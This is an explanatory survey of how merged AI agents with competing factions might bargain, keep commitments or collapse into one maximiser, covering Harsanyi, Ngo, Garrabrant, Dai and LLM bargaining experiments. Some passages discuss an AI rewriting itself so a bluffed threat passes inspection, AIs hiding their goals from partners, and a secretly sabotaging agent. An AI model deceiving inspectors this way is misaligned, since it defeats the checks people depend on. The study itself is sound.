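When asked in 2014 why one shouldn't just apply updateless reasoning to the parliament, Dai knew of no specific argument against it. But the conclusion was counterintuitive, the theory might be wrong, and nobody knew what its mathematics would imply for humans. The mathematics was also incomplete, because it required a way to handle uncertainty about the results of calculations an agent hasn't yet done.

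Deciding how far back the agent should go is also difficult. If the factions judge every policy from the moment of the merger, they will honour the bets they actually made. If they go back further, to a time when neither AI knew the size of the universe, the forest faction might claim benefits under a deal that the two never discussed. The electricity faction could pick a different starting point, from which the same deal would have been unattractive. Factions that judge policies from an earlier point are more likely to keep real agreements, but they may also have more disputes over hypothetical ones.

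### Why keep the promises of a less informed self?

Ngo (2024), in *Coalitional agency*, considers agents whose goals behave like self-interested factions that are aware of their situation. Such factions might make agreements, but Ngo asks what would make these binding without outside enforcement. Later versions of the agent could be under great pressure to break commitments made by earlier ones, especially if the earlier versions turned out to be badly mistaken and keeping their promises now meant giving up a lot. The earlier versions usually wouldn't be clever enough to predict whether later ones would keep their word. This removes the advantage Tom had when Eve could foresee his behaviour.

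Ngo tentatively argues from symmetry. If an agent breaks the commitments of its past self, it can't expect its future self to keep the commitments it makes now. An agent that trusts itself can make plans and promises that stretch over years, which benefits all its successive versions. Keeping commitments might therefore be a natural point of convergence for many agents. Ngo presents this as speculation and says that a main aim of the research is to find out whether such a point exists.

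Ngo connects this with updateless decision theory, which roughly prescribes respecting one's past selves, including hypothetical ones that never existed. Ngo acknowledges that this last part is a complication. Ngo also thinks keeping old promises will usually take only a small share of an agent's resources, because an agent that has become more capable has more resources than it had when it made them.

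The symmetry applies to some extent to the forest and electricity factions. Suppose a dry summer has raised the forest faction's weight to 0.75, and it is considering ignoring the rest of the settlement. If the factions give the same probabilities for the next summer and it isn't dry, the forest faction's weight will drop to 0.3. It would then want the electricity faction to respect the terms. As long as either faction might later be the weaker one, both have a reason to preserve the habit of keeping agreements.

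That reason disappears if the stronger faction no longer expects to need protection. A faction whose rival has zero weight will never be the weaker one under the formula. The argument also depends on future selves treating a breach as a precedent. A future self might conclude that the agent drops only those commitments that new evidence has shown to rest on a serious error, and so keep all the others. Many people would find that policy sensible, but a lost bet always looks like an error afterwards, so an exception for errors would release the loser from every bet.

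Some discoveries change the concepts the factions used to make their agreement. Ngo gives the example of a medieval believer who wants above all for his soul to reach heaven, then comes to believe that neither souls nor heaven exist. He could drop the goal or replace it with something related, such as avoiding torture while he is alive. Critch's formula doesn't cover such a case, because it applies only to observations to which both parties could assign a probability beforehand. Critch also told Filan that the framework doesn't properly deal with agents that change their minds just by thinking for longer. If the forest faction came to doubt that "forest" was the right name for what it valued, no condition in the settlement would apply. The factions would have to decide what the old terms now meant, and each would have an interest in the answer.

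## Would a full settlement leave any factions?

If two AIs could agree in advance on what to do in every situation, they might merge into one agent with a single goal that encodes the whole agreement. No factions would then remain to reopen the settlement. A theorem from welfare economics suggests that rational parties would do this. Critics reply that real parties would rarely foresee enough, or trust each other enough, to give up all their separate power.

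### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's theorem of 1955, which Hänni and Popper applied to moral uncertainty, concerns how a group's preferences between lotteries should depend on its members' preferences. As *Measure of Morality* (2025) sets it out, the theorem assumes that every member obeys the axioms of expected utility theory and that the group does too. It adds a condition known as Pareto indifference, under which the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. The group's utility function must then have the form

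v = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c

where each u is a member's utility function, each w is a fixed weight and c is a constant. The weights are positive if the group also prefers a lottery whenever at least one member does and no member prefers the alternative. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that the members could be the several owners of one agent, or one person's competing interests.

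The power line example shows why the total has to be linear. Cancelling the line is worth 1 to the forest faction and 0 to the electricity faction, the direct route is worth 0 and 1, and the long route is worth 0.7 to each. We can add a fourth outcome, a line that cuts through the forest but never carries power, which is worth 0 to both. Let the merged agent's utility be a for cancellation, b for the direct route and 0 for the failed line.

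One lottery gives a 50% chance of the long route and a 50% chance of the failed line. A second gives a 35% chance of cancellation, a 35% chance of the direct route and a 30% chance of the failed line. Each lottery is worth 0.35 to each faction, so both factions are indifferent between them, and the merged agent must be too. Half of its utility for the long route therefore equals 0.35a + 0.35b, which makes the long route worth 0.7a + 0.7b. The same reasoning works for any other option, so a and b are the fixed weights.

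Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but later writers found several correct proofs. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) extends the result, proving that if a group violates the Pareto condition only slightly, its choices still come close to maximising a weighted sum.

### The argument for a single maximiser

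Harsanyi assumed that the group obeys the axioms, but another argument starts from what the AIs want before they merge. If a proposed merger left both with less than they could have had, they would choose a better one, so they should end up with a Pareto optimal result. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) explains that every such result maximises a weighted sum for some choice of weights. The AIs can bargain over the result, work out the weights, and build an agent that maximises that sum. Critch and Russell showed that this works provided that the parties share all their beliefs.

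Every part of the agent also has to use the same weights. Suppose one department counts the forest faction's utility double and approves a project worth +1 to the forest faction and −1.5 to the electricity faction. Another department counts the electricity faction's utility double and approves a project worth −1.5 to the forest faction and +1 to the electricity faction. Each project passes its department's test by 0.5, but together they leave both factions 0.5 worse off. An agent whose parts weight the factions differently therefore wastes resources that a single maximiser would save.

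The method works smoothly when factions value extra resources less the more they already have. If each faction's utility is the square root of its share of a budget, an agent with weights of 0.55 and 0.45 splits the money about 60 to 40, and slightly different weights produce a slightly different split. The method is less precise when the factions' gains and losses trade off at a constant rate. With a random dictator lottery as the fallback, the forest and electricity factions agreed on the long route with a 12% chance of cancellation. An agent that gave the forest faction exactly 70% of the weight would rate that mixture and certain cancellation equally, and would rate no option higher.

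These results describe only the agent's choices, so an agent could contain two arguing factions and still choose as a single maximiser would. At a Pareto optimal result, though, no change would be acceptable to both factions, because one can gain only at the other's expense.

### Agreements that remove vetoes

AI alignment researcher John Wentworth once argued that a committee whose members can all veto changes might never waste an opportunity, despite having no utility function. Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, convinced him otherwise. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) set out the new argument in *Why Not Subagents?*, using themselves as the committee. John and David share a pizza and can swap it for another only if both agree.

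| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. As a pair, they have no preference between anchovy and either of the other toppings, but both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom. The three toppings therefore can't be equally good to the pair, and no utility function fits their joint choices.

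They can do better with a contract. Suppose that over many meals they would refuse 100 swaps from mushroom to anchovy and 200 from anchovy to pepperoni. Under the contract, John gives up his veto, and a random draw at signing decides whether David gives up his, with a probability of 50%. On average, 100 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and 100 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni, so the net effect is to replace 100 mushroom pizzas with pepperoni. John loses 100 points on the first kind of swap and gains 200 on the second, while David gains 200 on the first and loses 100 on the second.

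Wentworth and Lorell argue that whenever a committee's preferences have a gap like this, its members have a reason to sign another contract. The process stops only when the committee can rank all its options, and it then behaves like one utility maximiser. They list several weaknesses in this argument. It assumes that John and David expect the same offers, and that they look ahead when signing but not when swapping. If John and David learn more about what people will offer, a fixed ranking may no longer suit them, and the contract may have to be a conditional policy.

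The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that the argument considers only one way of handling gaps in the ranking, in which each party vetoes whatever looks worse at that moment. Parties who plan ahead would see that anchovy can lead to pepperoni and would accept both swaps, without ever ranking anchovy against the other two. Short-sighted parties would never find out what they had missed, so they would see no reason to sign the contract. This weakens the claim that a committee must end up with a complete ranking, but the contract would still be an improvement for parties who start with short-sighted vetoes.

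Another reader pointed out that some changes can't be undone. If two castaways expect a rescue boat with room for only one, no later trade can compensate the one who stays behind, and their talks may end without agreement. Designing a merged agent's successor could be such a decision.

### Ten cakes

Ngo thinks that a weighted sum is too rigid a form for an agreement. His example has two agents, Alice and Bob (not the Alice with the moral parliament), who care only about how much cake they get. Suppose there are ten cakes and each agent's utility is the number it receives. If Alice has 51% of the weight, giving her everything scores 5.1, an even split scores 5 and giving Bob everything scores 4.9. Maximizing the weighted sum therefore gives Alice all ten cakes, and would give Bob all ten if he had 51%.

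With equal weights, every division scores 5, so the merged agent is indifferent between them and the smallest incentive could decide which it picks. Ngo imagines an ally of Alice's who offers the merged agent cheaper pies on condition that Alice eats them, which might divert Bob's resources to feeding her.

Alice and Bob could toss a coin for the cakes. But a weighted-sum maximiser never prefers a toss to both of its possible results, so in choosing the toss they would be giving up the standard form of rationality. The loser would also have a strong incentive to renege, because they would have gone from an expected five cakes to none.

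One reader answered that the merged agent could first toss the coin, then permanently become a maximiser for whichever side won. If the original agents have already shut down and handed over their resources, no loser remains to break the agreement. Ngo pointed out that Harsanyi's theorem allows a single weighted average, not a lottery between several. This is a fair point about the theorem, but the coin toss still leaves a single maximiser in charge, with no factions.

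Another reader argued that an agent whose utility really is linear in cake wouldn't mind an indifferent partner. Suppose the merged agent has £60. Half the time a cake costs £5 to deliver to Alice and £6 to deliver to Bob, and half the time the costs are reversed. Splitting the money evenly gives one of them 6 cakes and the other 5, so each expects 5.5. Spending it all on whoever is cheaper to supply gives that person 12, so each expects 6.

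Ngo accepted the arithmetic but objected that the deal would fail under slightly less ideal conditions. Each agent would have a reason to misreport its costs during the talks, and an agent that discovered it would always be the expensive one would have a reason to defect. Outsiders could also change the costs on purpose. Ngo takes these problems as hints that expected utility theory leaves out something basic about how agents combine.

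### Rational AIs that refuse a rational merger

Dai had found a similar case in 2008. One AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and another gets 1 if at least 60% becomes staples. Each gets 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or each convert half of the universe.

Suppose a paperclip AI and a staple AI could merge into one agent, which would have a 95% chance of success if it pursued paperclips and a 94% chance if it pursued staples. If the merged agent maximised the sum of the two utilities, it would always make paperclips. The staple AI would know this and refuse to merge. If the merged agent instead chose its goal by tossing a fair coin, the paperclip AI would have a 47.5% chance of success and the staple AI a 47% chance, which both might accept. A reader later pointed out that the odds needn't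 be even. An AI with a 30% chance of winning a war should accept anything better than 30%.

Dai's other example involves beliefs. Two AIs find a safe with a combination lock. Trying a combination costs $1, which would be worth 2 if they spent it elsewhere, and the contents are worth 3. Each AI is 90% sure of a different combination. On its own, each would expect 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from its guess and would try it. A merged agent that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance, expect only 1.35 from it, and try neither. The AIs would therefore refuse this merger as well.

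*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* notes that Harsanyi's theorem assumes everyone uses the same probabilities, so the theorem doesn't cover the safe. One way to merge AIs with different beliefs is to let their weights shift with the evidence, as in Critch's formula. Dai concluded that standard decision theory was made for individuals, and that an AI acting for a group may need a wider notion of rationality.

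### Fairness across possible worlds

The researcher Scott Garrabrant has proposed such a notion, called geometric rationality. A geometrically rational agent calculates each faction's expected utility from a plan, then takes the weighted geometric average across factions. This is the Nash product with a fallback of zero, so the agent may prefer a lottery to either of its outcomes, as *unpacking geometric rationality* explains. It would split Ngo's ten cakes evenly between Alice and Bob, since 5 × 5 is larger than the product of any other split.

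Garrabrant's main example is a married couple, also called Alice and Bob, deciding where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta, and Bob has a stronger preference for Boston. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which he would like most. The utilities in the table are invented to match the story.

| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
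| Boston | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.47 |

If California were not an option, the couple would choose Boston. With California in the plan, they choose Atlanta as the second choice, because Bob already does well in the more likely case. Adding the same chance of California to both options reverses their preference, which violates the independence axiom. Someone maximising the plain sum would prefer Boston in both situations.

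Suppose the offer then falls through. Judged from that moment, Boston has the larger product, so someone could apparently charge the couple a small fee to change their plan. Garrabrant answers that the couple wouldn't pay. Like an updateless agent, they stick to the plan they made before they knew the outcome, because they care about fairness across everything that might have happened.

Critics of the example suggested that Bob should get Boston and compensate Alice. Garrabrant agrees that this would be better if Bob could pay her efficiently, but assumes that he can't for a decision this large. Another critic wrote that an ordinary utility function can describe the couple if it treats "Atlanta after a lost job offer" as a different outcome from plain Atlanta. The couple would then formally satisfy the axioms. But the value of Atlanta would depend on how likely the offer had been and on what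 each spouse had stood to gain, so the fairness rule would still determine that value.

After the offer falls through, Bob has a reason to reopen the plan, since Boston is worth 0.7 to him and Atlanta 0.1. A couple needs Bob to keep his word, but a machine that computed the products in advance and followed the result would not need such a promise.

### Coalitional agency

In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo tries to explain agents that keep their factions. In this theory, an agent has particular goals, which act like self-interested parties, and a general drive to make those goals simpler and more consistent. The goals and the drive bargain with one another. An agent devoted to one simple goal is the extreme case in which the drive always wins. Goals that gained influence early may keep it even after other parts of the agent become much cleverer, much as childhood goals still affect adults. Ngo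 also compares such an agent to the United States, which began as a coalition of states and still balances their rights against central power.

A complete plan for every situation is far too large to negotiate, as the earlier calculation of possible histories showed. In 2025 Ngo suggested that the parties would instead agree on a way of making decisions, and compared four kinds of agreement.

| What the parties agree on | Advantages | Disadvantages |
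|---|---|---|
| A complete plan | Pareto optimal | Useless in situations that nobody foresaw |
| A weighted sum to maximise | Obeys the standard axioms | Inflexible, and gives no method of construction |
| A decision procedure | Flexible and possible to construct | Open to manipulation, and hard to reason about |
| A procedure that each party does best by following | Flexible, constructible and hard to manipulate | Hard to design or reason about |

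Economists call the property in the last row incentive compatibility. Ngo's examples include giving each faction sole charge of one type of decision, choosing a faction at random for each decision, and dividing a cake by having one person cut and the other choose.

Such procedures protect people who don't know each other's tastes, but they can leave everyone with less of what they like. Suppose a cake is half lemon and half chocolate, Alice likes only lemon and Bob likes only chocolate. Alice can guarantee herself half of the lemon by cutting the cake into two identical pieces, and Bob then gets half of the chocolate. If they could trust each other to report their tastes honestly, Alice could have all the lemon and Bob all the chocolate.

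Ngo sketches a fuller design with three institutions. Factions trade bets on what will happen, and the market prices serve as the agent's beliefs. They bid for the right to carry out a plan and collect the reward it earns, which discourages them from exaggerating its value. They settle conflicts between values by voting, using Newberry and Ord's lottery over ballots. Ngo admits that this lottery rewards factions for taking extreme positions at first to win concessions.

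Ngo conjectures that utility maximisers who bargained over procedures would often arrive at something like this design, but nobody has proved it. One commenter doubted that incentive compatibility could define a coalition, because any procedure becomes incentive compatible if one treats the parties' strategies as part of it. The commenter also noted that a market with perfect competition and no transaction costs reaches Pareto optimal results while its traders stay separate, so transaction costs may be a better measure of how far a group is from being a single agent.

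### Can the parties check each other's goals?

Ngo answered a reader's Pareto argument for a single maximiser with the example of a marriage. If each spouse makes some of the decisions, their choices will sometimes clash, and both could do better. One spouse could instead make every decision while giving full weight to the other's interests. Few people would agree to this, because nothing would force the spouse in charge to keep caring. So each keeps some power and accepts that some decisions will clash. Ngo thinks that democracies accept inefficient competition for the same reason.

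Dai replied with a procedure called secure joint construction, which builds on an idea from Tim Freeman. As in Dai's original plan for a merger, two AIs build a successor together and check its code as they build. They then shut down and give the successor everything they own.

The design can also handle one side backing out at the last minute. If only one AI hands over its resources, the new machine acts as that AI would have acted alone, so the AI loses nothing by going first. Two readers of Dai's proposal worked out a simple model in which each AI submits a joint plan and a fallback, and the machine follows the joint plan only if the two submissions match. Any result can then be an equilibrium if it gives each AI at least what it could have guaranteed itself. Dai aimed to make courts unnecessary, but the AIs would still have to bargain over which of these results to choose.

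Ngo doubts that the procedure would help most AIs. If an AI's code contains an explicit utility function, the parties can copy it into the successor. But if the AI is a neural network that nobody can interpret, watching the construction reveals little about what the AI wants. An AI might also threaten to become very angry unless it gets more cake. Even if it was bluffing at first, it could rewrite itself to make the threat true and then pass any inspection.

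Dai suggested that the parties could examine each other's history, including their training, to learn what their goals were before the talks. A superintelligent AI might have a good idea of its partner's real goals anyway. Ngo replied that an equally capable partner would apply just as much intelligence to hiding them. Another participant thought that AIs might learn to reveal their inner workings to each other on equal terms, since both would gain from a deal without deception. None of them could settle by argument whether it is easier to verify an AI's goals or to disguise them.

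### When does every faction gain from joining?

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) studies a mathematical model of agents made of other agents. Each agent is a probability distribution over outcomes and samples its actions from that distribution. Its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome. This matches language model training, where a model scores better the more probability it assigns to the text that actually comes next.

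Logarithmic pooling combines several agents by multiplying the probabilities they give to each outcome, with each probability raised to the power of that agent's weight, and then rescaling the products to add up to 1. This amounts to taking a weighted sum of the agents' utilities and turning it back into probabilities. An agent gains from joining if its expected utility is higher under the pooled distribution than under its own.

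The table applies this to the power line, with equal weights and invented probabilities. Both factions strongly favour the long route, but they disagree about the alternatives.

| Distribution | Cancel | Direct route | Long route | Each faction's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest faction alone | 9% | 1% | 90% | −0.36 (forest) |
| Electricity faction alone | 1% | 9% | 90% | −0.36 (electricity) |
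| Simple average of the two | 5% | 5% | 90% | −0.45 |
| Logarithmic pool | 3.1% | 3.1% | 93.8% | −0.32 |

Pooling makes both factions better off because it gives more probability to the option they both like most, while averaging makes both worse off. Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never benefit one member without harming another. They compare averaging to a random dictatorship, in which a faction suffers whenever its opponent's ballot is drawn.

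They also prove that when only two outcomes are possible, logarithmic pooling can't benefit both of two agents with different beliefs, because the pooled probability always falls between theirs. If both lean towards the same outcome, the more confident one loses, and if they lean opposite ways, both lose. With three or more outcomes, every member can gain, but some sets of agents are incompatible whatever weights they use. The factions in the table gain because they nearly agree. If each gave 45% to its favourite, 45% to the long route and 10% to its rival's favourite, an equal pool would make both worse off.

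When every member of a pool gains, any combined distribution close enough to the original one also has a decomposition in which every member gains. But a faction made up of smaller agents can benefit from a merger that leaves one of them worse off. If this happened within the forest faction, the smaller agent that lost out would have a reason to object.

Another theorem applies when training strengthens one faction, say by raising the weight of a helpful component, but keeps the model's overall behaviour almost unchanged. If the increase is large compared with the permitted change in behaviour, and no component that agrees with the helpful one loses weight, then an opposing component must gain weight. Lee and colleagues offer this as a possible mechanism for the "Waluigi effect", in which training a model to be helpful makes it easier to prompt into hostility.

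None of this shows that trained models contain factions. Lee and colleagues prove that one can split any distribution into any number of different agents, and they say that these agents need not correspond to anything identifiable in a network. Their agents also make no threats or promises, and their model covers one moment at a time. It describes which coalitions would benefit all their members, but not whether the members would keep renegotiating.

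### Would one faction take over?

A critic of Ngo's theory argued that a coalition that bargains in Garrabrant's way is unstable, because its members might pick a leader at random, which would make the agent an ordinary maximiser again. Ngo answered that a random leader is very far from Pareto optimal. Coalitions can decay, as countries can fall into dictatorship, but Ngo thinks countries that do so tend to lose out to those that don't.

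The first part of this answer depends on whether the factions have a good compromise available. In the power line example, a randomly chosen leader would give each faction an expected 0.5, while the compromise of the long route gives each 0.7. In the ten cakes example, a random leader gives each agent an expected five cakes, the same as an even split. The answer also doesn't apply to a leader who serves an agreed weighted sum, which can be Pareto optimal, though lack of trust is an obstacle to having such a leader.

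The comparison with countries is weaker. Another reader replied that democracies have been dominant only since the eighteenth century, and could lose their advantage once AI does most of the work that people do now. Competition also wouldn't protect the coalition inside a merged agent that had absorbed all its rivals.

Ngo also expects factions to last for a reason unrelated to mistrust. Parts of an agent that learn about different things will think in different concepts. When one part invents a clever plan, another may have good reason from experience to expect the plan to fail, even if it can't explain the problem in the concepts the plan uses. If all the parts were forced to think in the same way, the agent would lose such warnings. Ngo grants that this advantage would disappear in an agent that could plan in the real world as precisely as the program Stockfish plans in chess, but thinks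 even a superintelligent AI would fall well short of that.

This gives designers a reason to keep different sources of advice, though not necessarily different goals. One commenter objected that people who build a powerful AI want its goals to stay the same, and that conflict between parts with limited rationality is hard to predict. A merged agent could try to get both varied advice and stable goals by letting its parts disagree about what will work while they all serve one agreed goal.

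### Which assumptions decide the dispute?

Both sides accept the mathematics of Harsanyi's theorem but disagree about whether its conditions would hold for real AIs. Some of those conditions matter much more than others for whether factions would survive.

Rejecting the independence axiom doesn't by itself create factions. Dai's coin-tossing agent and Garrabrant's fair agent both break the axiom, but a designer could write either as a single calculation in which no part has aims of its own. The same is true when the AIs have different beliefs, since a single program can use a formula to shift its weights. These cases show that a merged agent need not maximise one fixed sum, but they don't settle whether any part of it could renegotiate.

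Whether a full settlement leaves any factions depends on three other assumptions. The AIs must be able to write down accurately what they want, including for situations they have never met. Each must be able to check that the successor will pursue what they wrote. And the original AIs must give up their power completely, so that one that later regrets the deal can't act on its regret. If all three assumptions hold, a full settlement leaves no factions. If the first fails, someone has to interpret the agreement when a new case arises, and each AI will want a say in the interpretation. If the second or third fails, each AI will want to keep some power as protection.

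Companies come closer to meeting these conditions than countries do. A company's aim of making money for its shareholders is simple enough for another company to buy it and combine the two. Ngo makes a similar point about royal marriages, which could unite countries, such as those that became Spain, by reducing each country's tangled interests to its ruler's. In Ngo's view, such mergers were easy because the goals were legible.

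This worries Dai, who expects that if AIs with explicit utility functions can merge easily, everyone else will feel pressure to adopt an explicit utility function, either to join the winning coalition or to defend themselves against it. Humans and the AIs that serve them might then fix their goals before they understand what those goals should be. Ngo is more hopeful, because few agents alive at any time would want their own goals simplified, so they share a reason to limit that kind of competition.

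## What have working AI systems and experiments shown?

The dispute over whether factions would survive a merger concerns AIs that nobody has built. But researchers have built programs that contain several moral theories, and have tested how language models bargain and whether they keep agreements. Many of these experiments record only one decision. A few follow agents through repeated decisions, and fewer still check whether the agents carry out their deals.

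### Two voting rules in a trolley world

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained small agents by reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error to earn more reward. A utilitarian theory and a deontological theory each had their own rewards and competed for control of the same agent as it moved around a grid. In the basic scenario, a runaway trolley is heading for X people, and the agent can either stand on a switch that diverts it towards one bystander or do nothing. In other versions, the agent can push a large man onto the track, sometimes after lying to a guard, or trigger a "doomsday" that harms a great many people.

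Their first rule, Nash voting, gives each theory an equal budget of votes to spend for or against actions during a run. The agent multiplies each theory's votes by its credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total. (The name refers to the Nash equilibrium, in which no voter can gain by changing only her own votes, not to the Nash bargaining solution.) When each run had one trolley problem, both theories spent all their votes because unspent votes were worthless. The theory with more credence therefore always won, however many people were on the track. When one budget had to cover two problems, the agent saved votes if the first problem was minor, much as Casella's voters did.

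The rule did worse when a compromise was available. The table shows how the theories value three options.

| | Push the large man | Divert the trolley towards two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian theory | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontological theory | −4 | −1 | 0 |

If X is large, diverting the trolley is close to the best option under both theories. Nash voting almost never chose it, because the theory with slightly more credence could always impose its preferred option. The theories could vote but not negotiate, whereas Newberry and Ord's delegates negotiate before voting. Compromises occasionally appeared when Ecoffet and Lehman varied each theory's opponent during training, which kept the theory from tailoring its votes to defeat a known opponent. A merged agent would probably lack this uncertainty, because its factions would know each other too well.

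In variance voting, the program sets the votes instead of leaving them to the theories. It estimates how good each action is under each theory, then rescales the estimates to equalise the theories' spread. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compared a similar method with bargaining, but this version uses each theory's average spread across situations. This agent did choose the compromise when the credences were close, and it followed the utilitarian theory more often as X grew.

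Its weakness was that adding a doomsday option, which neither theory would ever choose, could change the agent's decision. In a simplified case, the credences are equal, one bystander is on the side track, and X is equally likely to be 2 or 10. The utilitarian theory values diverting at −1 and doing nothing at −X, while the deontological theory values them at −1 and 0. When X is 10, the rescaled utilitarian preference for diverting has a strength of 2.8, against 2.0 for the deontological preference for doing nothing, so the agent diverts the trolley. Adding doomsday, which Ecoffet and Lehman value at −300 for the utilitarian theory and −10 for the deontological one, reduces these strengths to 0.06 and 0.22, so the agent lets the trolley hit ten people. Abdullah's grants changed in the same way when someone proposed injecting rats with random chemicals. Nash voting didn't have this fault,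 but its training often failed to settle on a stable equilibrium.

These experiments measured which action an agent took in one or two decisions. They included no agreements between theories, so they could not show whether such agreements would be kept.

### Automated parliaments and an ethical planner

Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler designed an Automated Moral Parliament made of language models, with delegates for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The delegates are supposed to debate and then vote on the assumption that a lottery will decide the outcome, as in Newberry and Ord's version. In the detailed design, each delegate consists of three models: one writes an answer to a moral question, another edits the other delegates' answers, and the third scores answers by the delegate's theory. The answer with the highest credence-weighted total score wins, so the last step is closer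 to a weighted sum than to a vote.

Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the scoring. After seeing 40 examples, the chatbots Claude, Bard and ChatGPT scored 20 new answers separately for each theory, and the researchers compared the results with scores that humans had chosen. The squared errors added up to 2.98, 3.39 and 3.78. When the same chatbots saw no examples and gave only one score per answer, the totals were 4.60, 12.23 and 10.6. The average improvement was 57%, but the comparison was unfair to the single scores. The human scores differed between theories, so even the best possible single scores would have left an error of about 2.8. The test shows that chatbots of that period could roughly imitate three moral theories when grading, but it did not examine whether delegates could reach a compromise.

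The research organisation Rethink Priorities built the Moral Parliament Tool, a web application. Users divide the seats among moral worldviews, then compare how different voting and bargaining rules would split a charitable budget. The tool does calculations for its human users, and its delegates do not make plans.

A more recent program, described in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025), chooses whole plans instead of single actions. It considers every way each plan could turn out. There is an objection to an outcome under a moral theory if another plan could have led to a better outcome and looked better in advance. The program picks the plan with the fewest objections, weighted by how likely each outcome is.

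In the test case, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla, who may need it herself. When Hal's welfare and Carla's had equal rank, the program's plan was for Hal to steal. Stealing raised his expected score from −10.2 to −8.9 and lowered hers from 0 to −1.1. Adding a theory that forbids theft, at the same rank, raised the weight of objections from 0.109 to 0.237 but didn't change the plan.

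When Carla's welfare had the higher rank, Hal had to wait at home, because no benefit to him could justify any risk to her. A strict ranking therefore brings back a form of fanaticism, in which the smallest consideration in the top theory overrides everything in the theories below it. The program checks a plan for objections under each theory, but it has no way to trade objections between theories, and it outputs one verdict. The test problem had only 286 combinations of situation and time. Kolker and colleagues expect the computation to grow exponentially and recommend the program for small problems.

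### Six models discuss moral dilemmas

If the factions in a merged agent discussed a question before voting, the discussion itself might change the verdict. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) asked six language models to rate, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for the greater good. Each model first judged the dilemmas alone. Copies of the model then discussed them in pairs or threes for six rounds, with instructions to work towards a shared judgement.

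The groups were more willing to approve of directly harming one person to help others, such as by pushing somebody to their death. In these dilemmas, discussion raised the odds of a higher rating by about 80%. It made no significant difference when the harm was indirect, such as by flipping a switch. The effect varied between models, with the odds rising about fivefold for Gemma 3 but less than twofold for GPT-4.1, where they rose only in groups of three.

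Human groups shift in a similar direction, apparently because they focus more on consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues found no single explanation for the models' shift. GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a rule when the stakes were high, while groups of Llama 3.3 sometimes also became more accepting of choices with worse overall outcomes.

The members of each group were copies of one model, so they had no opposing goals and the shift cannot have come from bargaining. The shift supports Dale and Saad's concern that members of a parliament who deliberate may fall into groupthink. A faction could have its agreed share of the votes and still lose influence because discussion tends to push all the members one way. The experiment measured ratings of one dilemma at a time and did not test whether a group would reach the same view again later.

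### Good offers that never reached a vote

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) tested language models as parties to a negotiation, whereas Moore and colleagues had asked them to judge compromises as outsiders. Three copies of a model each represented a group and tried to get the most for it. One copy requested a plan, another chose the single plan to put to a vote, and all three voted. If the vote failed, each group received a fallback payoff. The table shows one of the games, in which a plan needed all three votes to pass.

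| Plan | Proposer | Requesting party | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested plan | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Plan the proposer offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The requesting party would have lost nine points under the proposer's plan, so it voted no, and everyone got the fallback. The proposer got 41 points, but a plan that was better than the fallback for everybody would have given it 57.

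The model Qwen3-Next-80B played 60 such games. In all 60, the party at risk asked for a plan that would benefit everyone, but the proposer put one to a vote in only six, although a random choice would have produced one about half the time. When Ali also showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, it offered a plan that would benefit everyone in 31 games. In both conditions, the voters accepted every plan that helped all three groups and vetoed every plan that harmed one.

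In an earlier set of games with GPT-4.1, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority rule, each at some group's expense. Only two passed under unanimity, and both helped everyone. A veto therefore protected the weaker groups but didn't produce the compromises a bargaining theorist would expect. A merged agent could find many of these missed compromises by having a part that belongs to no faction calculate who gains from each plan. Each game had one final offer, so these results concern single decisions.

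In *LLM Economist* (2025), a simulated society of language-model agents elects one of its members each year to set taxes, after each candidate has published a tax schedule. In one society of three, two workers kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25% worse off. In theory, the loser could have broken up the pair by promising one of them lower taxes, as the excluded faction did in the dispute over the dam and the power line, but the coalition held. This is a single illustration, but it shows that a settlement can last without being fair to everyone. The stability of a coalition may also depend on how the agents reason, since *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports that coalitions were more stable when a prompt guided the models step by step through their possible coalitions.

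Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, had the same five agents negotiate a series of projects. For each project, the agents had to settle five issues, such as budget and location, as a package, which needed four of the five votes to pass. One agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. The agents rated one another's trustworthiness after each negotiation and carried only those ratings into the next.

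The agents identified the saboteur within a few games. Knowing this did not significantly improve their results until the researchers also gave them guidance on how to use it, which raised agreement rates by up to 23 percentage points. Remembering who behaved badly may therefore not be enough to make repeated bargaining work as it does in game theory, where every player knows how to respond to a cheater.

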